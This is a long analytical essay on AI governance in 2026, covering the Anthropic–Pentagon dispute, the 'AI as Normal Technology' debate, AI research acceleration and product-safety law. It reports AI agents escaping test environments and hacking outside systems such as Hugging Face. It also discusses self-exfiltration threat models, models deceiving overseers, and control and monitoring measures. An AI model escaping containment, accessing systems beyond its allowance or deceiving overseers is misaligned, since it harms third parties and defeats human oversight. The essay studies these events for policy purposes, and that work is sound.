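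That is a reasonable demand, but the story differs from the real dispute. In the story, the company forbids the bomb's main use, which is what Truman wants it for. Anthropic forbade two uses and allowed many others, including intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and the district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or even see how the Pentagon was using the model. The story is more accurate about the company's own arsenal, since Anthropic keeps its models and could use them for purposes it denied to others.

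### Industrialization instead of a bomb

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, accepts that private companies are not ideal stewards of superintelligence, but doesn't think the Pentagon is either. He compares AI to industrialization, which changed war, farming, medicine and nearly everything else, rather than to a self-contained weapon. On this view, the state should regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of taking control of the whole technology, much as it restricts explosives without owning every factory. He agrees that coordinating on AI safety would reduce risk, but doesn't know how to design a regulator that nobody could use to seize power.

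*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* supports him by arguing that nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production governments oversee. For other weapons, a government can leave the early steps of production open and keep only the last few to itself. Armies need electricity, for example, but no government has to keep power generation secret.

Patel's comparison explains why government ownership of all AI would be excessive, but it understates how hard it is to regulate uses. A general model can switch tasks in seconds, far faster than a textile mill could be converted into an arms factory. Enforcing a rule requires seeing what the model is doing, and few outsiders can see that when the military is using it for secret work. The comparison would also be a poor guide if one superintelligent system could give its owner a decisive advantage, because regulators might notice the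 dangerous use too late to stop it.

### Predicting coercion and justifying it

Thompson's argument raises the problem that predicting what a government will do doesn't show that it has a right to do it. If a gang demands protection money, a neighbor can predict that a shopkeeper who refuses will get a brick through the window. That may be a good reason for the shopkeeper to pay, but it doesn't give the gang a right to the money. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) reports that he meant to describe what governments do and that he did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

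Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that Thompson is probably right about how powerful states behave, but that Thompson slips from describing this behavior to telling people to accept it. A democratic government has a stronger claim to obedience than a gang because of elections and law, but an argument that rests only on power would apply equally to a dictatorship.

Wiblin also doubts that the comparison explains what the Pentagon did. If officials had believed that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would presumably have dealt with the whole industry, tried to stop designs from leaking to China, and asked Congress for new laws. Instead they punished one company over the terms of a contract. The United States put nuclear weapons under government control through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A similar law for AI would be an alternative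 to the two options Thompson offered.

Some of Anthropic's critics based their arguments on democracy rather than power. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argued that even a ban on targeting civilians involves hard decisions about who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should make them. Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to end the contract and find another supplier, but not to try to ruin the company. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should be able to use AI as it wishes.

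Other critics accused Wiblin and his allies of hypocrisy because they had spent years asking for government control of AI. He replied that a person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if the chief demands bribes to open them. Both replies depend on how the government wants to use its power, which the nuclear comparison doesn't specify.

### What the courts decided

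The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law the Pentagon had cited covers secret sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over a contract.

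Her order undermines the idea that Anthropic could control the Pentagon's copy of Claude. Once the Pentagon is running a copy, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

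The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, under a broader law from 2018. The court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to make it fail, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a supplier's honest and open enforcement of its terms.

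On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

Neither court's decision depended on AI being as powerful as a nuclear bomb. The majority's reasoning in Washington could apply to a payroll software supplier whose updates might stop soldiers from getting paid. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in that court, came closest to Thompson's view. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. This argument is about who has authority, and it would also apply to much weaker technology.

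At the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon focused more on AI's unpredictability. Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without a kill switch, the government was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unlike a model, a bomb has no behavior of its own for a supplier to retrain. But other companies' models are unpredictable too, so replacing Claude with one of them would not remove the problem.

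### Power, uses and control

| Argument | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: do not sell the chips | The scale of AI's power | The chips' many peaceful uses |
| Huang: sell them | General use | What a very large number of chips can do together |
| Thompson: the company must defer to the state | Scale of power, and who controls it | Rival suppliers, and limits on what the state may do |
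| Torenberg: someone has to be in charge, and it should be the government | Scale of power, and who controls it | General use |
| Patel: regulate dangerous uses | General use | The chance that one system proves decisive |

Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics suggest. In the essay where he promises "almost unimaginable power", he also calls for firm limits on what democracies do with AI, so he wanted to keep some of that power from the US government as well as from China's. His nuclear comparison could not support that position by itself, because nearly everyone who hears "nuclear weapons" assumes that the US government should have them and private companies should not.

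The comparison also obscures one of Amodei's reasons for refusing the Pentagon. He thought Claude might choose the wrong target. Truman did not have this worry when deciding whether to drop the bomb, because people chose the city.

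## AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity

Patel's comparison of AI to industrialization resembles an earlier argument by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across most of the economy, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to have profound effects, but over decades, because organizations change slowly even when machines improve quickly. If they are right, people will have time to notice most of the dangers and deal with them.

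Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not use "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" to mean unimportant or harmless. The essay lists massive job losses in some occupations, concentration of power and mass surveillance among the risks of AI. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name in September 2025, they point out that cars and social media changed society in ways nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have told readers that they were offering an alternative to the idea of impending superintelligence.

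*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the view that AI is a normal technology may still allow for human-level machines within decades. People would then have to debate whether the machines were conscious and deserved legal rights, and "normal" would be an odd word for that. The complaint about the label is fair, but the argument is about how an invention comes to affect society.

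### Why factories waited decades for electricity

*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electric motor as its central example. Motors existed in the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work, and the shaft kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shaft, which gained them little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building, and managers and workers had to learn a new way of running the factory. According to an IMF article (2025), AI will probably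 also need new kinds of organization, as steam and computing did.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate the invention of a method from its application in products, and both of these from adoption. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, splits adoption in two, which makes four stages:

1. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
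2. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. Individuals start using the editor to make simple apps.
4. Organizations, laws and habits adapt, and software made for one person becomes common.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, which are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers couldn't let an unsafe car practice freely in traffic. Hospitals learned a similar lesson from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in tests by Epic, its maker, but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

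### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, so they want most of the safeguards at that stage. They believe people can control AI systems without first aligning them. Operators can audit a system, monitor it as it runs, and install fail-safes that stop it. They can also give it access only to what its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. For example, an agent that maintains servers does not need to read the engineers' email, and without that access it might never learn that they plan to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of control does not seem especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

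Narayanan and Kapoor take the same approach to misuse. They would rather stop phishing with better email filters and browsers than with models that refuse to write persuasive emails, because honest businesses need persuasive emails too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general policy is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of measures governments can take: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills that later defenses will need, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation for AI because they think it is infeasible, would concentrate the market in a few companies, and would leave society relying on a single barrier.

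The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* develops this part of the argument. Programs called fuzzers, which look for security holes by feeding software huge amounts of odd input, have long been far better at this than unaided people. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard tools for defenders. The essay also notes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. The case for resilience against misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, defenders have some advantages, because someone with instructions for a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

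Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of patient work, but they still prefer it to non-proliferation. They think non-proliferation would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, disputes six of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter.

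In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that sepsis software is the wrong example of how slowly AI spreads, because a hospital has to buy it, install it and train staff, while any doctor can open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of the other use was for work like transcribing dictated notes. The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that the important users in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armies, so the caution of a typical hospital makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay.

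The second dispute is about whether anything limits how fast AI can progress. The AI Futures Project argues that the two decades self-driving cars took cannot reflect a law of nature, because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It thinks AI needs more data than people do, and expects this to change. One reader replied that evolution may have already given teenagers much of the skill. Both sides expect AI to take over AI research gradually, but the AI Futures Project notes that a change without sudden jumps can still be very fast.

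Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence a confused idea, since nobody can measure intelligence on one scale. They care more about power, which people get from their tools, including AI. The reply points out that size is hard to define too. A long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person, depending on what you measure, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters finished in a statistical tie, after a gap of 20 points per question in spring 2025. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only barely. The persuasion prediction looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI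 systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, so the study does not quite settle whether the prediction was wrong.

The AI Futures Project accepts control without alignment as a way to manage early systems. It expects this to fail against a much smarter system, as a good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies also have to make sure that their own staff are loyal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment. This supports the project's view, since the escape happened at a leading developer and involved systems far short of superintelligence. Better controls might have prevented it, but it weakens the claim that control is fairly easy.

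Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that nobody can foresee. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project adds that in early March 2020 many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. COVID-19 is a single example chosen in hindsight, and many other scares came to nothing. But the project is right that being unsure whether a danger is real doesn't justify ignoring it.

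Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for what comes after the world they describe, because people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have prepared for electricity. The AI Futures Project guesses that, on their view, the later dangers are 50 to 100 years away. It expects those dangers much sooner, but argues that even on the longer timeline we would be leaving the problem to our children, as earlier generations left antibiotic resistance to theirs.

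In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI Futures Project's reply mostly "talks past us". The AI Futures Project sees self-improvement as the main point of disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They think a self-improving AI would still face external obstacles, such as regulation, that a better design could not remove. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The two sides agree on transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies".

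### Adoption in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

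These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They distinguish *deployment*, which puts a tool within people's reach, from *diffusion*, in which people change how they work. ChatGPT's "thinking" models were available for almost a year before even 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours. The study put the gain in labor productivity at no more than 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours:

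3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

The surveys may miss some informal use. An employee who uses a chatbot without telling anyone counts in Gallup's figures but perhaps not in an employer's answer to the Census Bureau. Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. People had years to get used to the internet while computers got cheaper, whereas new AI features reach everyone at once. But if electricity is a guide, the profits will come only after companies reorganize, which most have barely begun to do.

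### Progress inside the laboratories

Developers measure part of their progress by *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

so a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. At the old rate, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year. At the new rate it rises by about 17%, since e^0.156 ≈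 1.17.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break in trend matching the one in the loss data.

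The jump could also be a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence about AI's own contribution, because METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company trying to measure it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for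 about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, which is that Anthropic may just have got the same boost as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training them to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up on three of its four metrics around the time reasoning models arrived. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models should keep improving at the new rate but not speed up further.

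If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through more compute and through better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

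progress in methods ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

and tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once she allows for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve.

A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold the laboratories back, so it matters whether AI can choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. It was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and AI's efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A test with eight set tasks cannot resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's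 remaining doubt, which is whether AI researchers, human or artificial, can find new paradigms instead of crowding around popular ideas.

Mathematics provides another kind of evidence. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, and OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how the work of multiplying large grids of numbers grows with their size. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that many researchers had expected 2. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that going beyond existing human knowledge would likely require interacting with people or experimenting on them. That is true of medicine and economic policy, but these proofs went well beyond what people knew without using human subjects. AI research falls somewhere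 between mathematics and medicine, because its experiments need expensive chips but no patients.

### Which dangers have to wait for adoption

AI adoption can be slow across the economy but fast inside an AI lab, because the lab skips most of the stages that delay other businesses. Its staff are experts, it doesn't have to buy the product, and it can use a new model long before customers can. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in the same autumn that a quarter of US businesses used AI.

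The comparison with electricity leaves this out. A company that made electric motors could refit its own factory first, but its motors would not then design better motors. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, makes a related objection, that a gradual start does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. How much this matters depends on the threat model:

| Threat model | Who has to adopt AI first |
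|---|---|
| Companies automate, and people lose income and influence | Much of the economy |
| A leader uses AI to seize power | An army or a few agencies |
| A terrorist uses a model to plan an attack | Only the terrorist |
| A misaligned model copies itself out of a laboratory | Only the developer |

If businesses adopt AI slowly, governments can watch what happens in the firms that automate early and change taxes or labor law before the rest follow. An army might adopt AI much faster than the average business, so there could be less time to prevent a coup. A terrorist can use AI without any institution having to change, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience against terrorism.

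The view of AI as an ordinary technology is least convincing for harms that don't depend on people adopting AI. It correctly holds that an AI in a laboratory can't rebuild industry or get a drug approved just by becoming smarter. But the AI doesn't have to do either to copy itself to other computers, because companies already rent them out over the internet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which didn't require customers to adopt anything.

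There may be little warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was published in November. If AI research had sped up sharply in the meantime, the warning would have described models several steps behind the newest ones.

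Safeguards for this threat model therefore have to work before release, and perhaps before a developer lets its own staff use a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Developers could stay within such a limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, or spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

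Such limits restrict what a developer does rather than who may have AI, so they avoid some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to non-proliferation. They would still be precautionary, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions meant to prevent harm that has not yet happened need a stronger justification. METR's findings provide part of that justification. Email filters and DNA screening cannot reveal that an unreleased model has begun to deceive its overseers, and only people with access to the developer's own systems could find that out in time.

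## AI risk under product-safety and consumer law

If safeguards have to work before a model is released, someone needs the power to require them. In 2026 regulators and campaigners looked for that power in product and consumer law. Applying such a law to AI means recasting the model as a product, its developer as a seller, and the people it harms as consumers. A regulator who relies on a poor comparison can lose in court.

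### A seller, a product and a buyer

Suppose a company sells a toaster with faulty wiring, and it burns down a customer's kitchen. The law handles this well. The customer can sue for the cost of the kitchen. If the box falsely claimed that the toaster had passed a safety test, the company also misled its customers. A regulator can order a recall, and the expense gives the company a reason to check its wiring next time.

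Judges and lawmakers have stretched these assumptions before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car whose wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought it from a dealer, not the maker. In 1969, California's Supreme Court extended similar protection to bystanders. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and nuclear regulators license a plant before anyone builds it.

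Two features of advanced AI are harder for product-safety law to handle. The first is that an AI can have aims nobody chose, which an engineer investigating an accident would not find in any blueprint. The second is that an AI can be copied. A toaster recall works because each toaster is in one kitchen. If an AI model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it even faster, by switching it off for every customer at once. But the company cannot recall a copy that has left those computers.

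### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

EU legislators modeled much of the 2024 AI Act on product-safety law. Most of a developer's duties depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for use in the EU as part of a business, even for free. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce *systemic risks* (roughly, harms that could spread widely across the EU), report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

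The European Commission is looking into incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, who outside each company evaluates the models, and how each company monitors their use.

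The Commission had still not opened formal cases by December 6. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was assessing the replies and could open proceedings in December or January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

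The companies may have a good defense in Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Several lawyers say the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 3(63) supports their reading, since its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

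The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The lawyers can reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market. On that reading, a developer is responsible for how it developed a model only if it releases that model.

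The defense is therefore strong if the company never sold the model that did the hacking. If the company was already selling it, the tests were not "prior to" its release, and the exemption does not obviously apply.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into a real company's servers fits that definition poorly, even though the agent has reached the real world.

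The exemption makes sense for most research. A university laboratory should not need a product regulator's approval before each experiment, and a prototype car on a closed track does not endanger the public. Legislators could assume that a product does little harm to the public until someone sells it, but an AI agent that can get onto the internet on its own could harm the public before then.

It also fails for a model that a company never intends to sell, such as one it uses only internally to design its next model. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, suggests that internal use is exempt from the duties only if it isn't essential to a product the company supplies to others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product. Until a court decides, a developer that wants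 to avoid the Act has some reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, where outsiders know least about it.

### The FTC and unfair or deceptive practices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a much older law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

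- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but it has not published a specific accusation. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

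A deception case could rest on a conflict between a developer's marketing material and its incident records. Suppose a developer promises hospitals in its marketing that it tests every agent in a sealed environment, but its engineers know, and its incident records show, that agents have got out twice. The FTC would not have to prove that AI is dangerous in general or settle any argument about superintelligence.

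Poor safeguards can be an unfair practice even if the company made no false promise about them. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC argued that Wyndham's weak security was unfair, and an appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the agency could bring such a case. An AI developer whose own agents do the hacking is in some ways in a worse position than Wyndham, because Wyndham was the victim of someone else's attack.

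The injured people don't have to be customers either. Neovi, the defendant in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), ran a website where anyone could print checks by typing in a bank account number. It did little to verify that users owned the accounts, so fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. An appeals court agreed that Neovi's conduct was unfair, although most of the victims had never dealt with the company. People whose data an escaped agent exposed could be in a similar position.

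But the FTC still has to show a substantial injury to consumers. If an agent escapes, copies nothing valuable and stops, hardly anyone has lost money, though the escape may be the best available evidence that the next one will be worse. The law also covers likely injuries, which helps with risks such as fraud, where the FTC can point to many earlier cases. The FTC would find it harder to show that an injury is likely if it has never happened. The third condition is also hard to apply to the gravest risks, since the FTC would have to weigh a small and disputed chance of catastrophe against benefits that millions of customers already enjoy.

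A successful case usually ends in an order that binds the company for 20 years and often requires regular outside audits. The company is generally fined only if it breaks the order or an existing rule. An order could usefully cover AI models that don't exist yet, but it would bind only the company that lost.

A law against false assurances can also make companies less candid. A company cannot break a promise about containment that it never made, so its lawyers may tell it to publish less. This effect is limited because leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

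Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has accused AI companies of exaggerating in the other direction. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports him saying that they are trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. The two suspicions are compatible, because a company could overstate both the danger of future AI and the quality of its present safeguards. But they require different evidence, and records of escaped agents would support only the suspicion about safeguards.

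### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

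1. having AI systems improve themselves
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The day after the filing, no judge had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

The first two items don't involve sales, so the suit reaches the period before release that the EU's exemption may protect. The plaintiffs did not have to be customers either. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. The claim matters because, since 2004, a private party has had to lose money or property before it can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted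 that an organization can meet this condition by spending staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission.

The Unfair Competition Law also suits harms that money cannot repair. A judge can order a company to stop a practice or return what it took, but cannot award damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's share registration that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

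That warning matters because ordinary liability works by making companies pay for the harm they do. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage each year is

0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

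Each year, a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 trillion to society as a whole, but a company that considered only its own losses would pay at most $10 billion for it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Larger damages do not solve it, because the company could not pay them.

It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that the companies have broken a law, because no California statute bans developing superintelligence. They therefore also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, a harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. California courts have applied this idea to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that three paint companies were liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing it was harmful. The children at risk had not bought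 the paint. However, doctors could measure the lead in a child's blood, whereas most of the harm described in the AI suit has not happened.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders as evidence of future harm. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the fear absurd, but they are still opinions, and Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes besides extinction. A judge who accepted his estimate would also have to consider the 75% chance that AI doesn't go that badly, in which case it might cure diseases.

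In the complaint, the plaintiffs also write that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. This describes well how governments treat the sale of medicines and aircraft, but it is less accurate about development. A chemist can usually invent a new compound without a license, and drug regulators step in when a company wants to test it on people. Exceptions include work with smallpox, where a laboratory accident could endanger the public. The plaintiffs would do better to compare AI with these exceptions than with ordinary products.

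Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to order a freeze on frontier AI development. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze would be a large decision for one trial court. Someone would have to define what counts as a new frontier model, check for secret training and decide when development could resume. The order also would not bind developers outside the suit.

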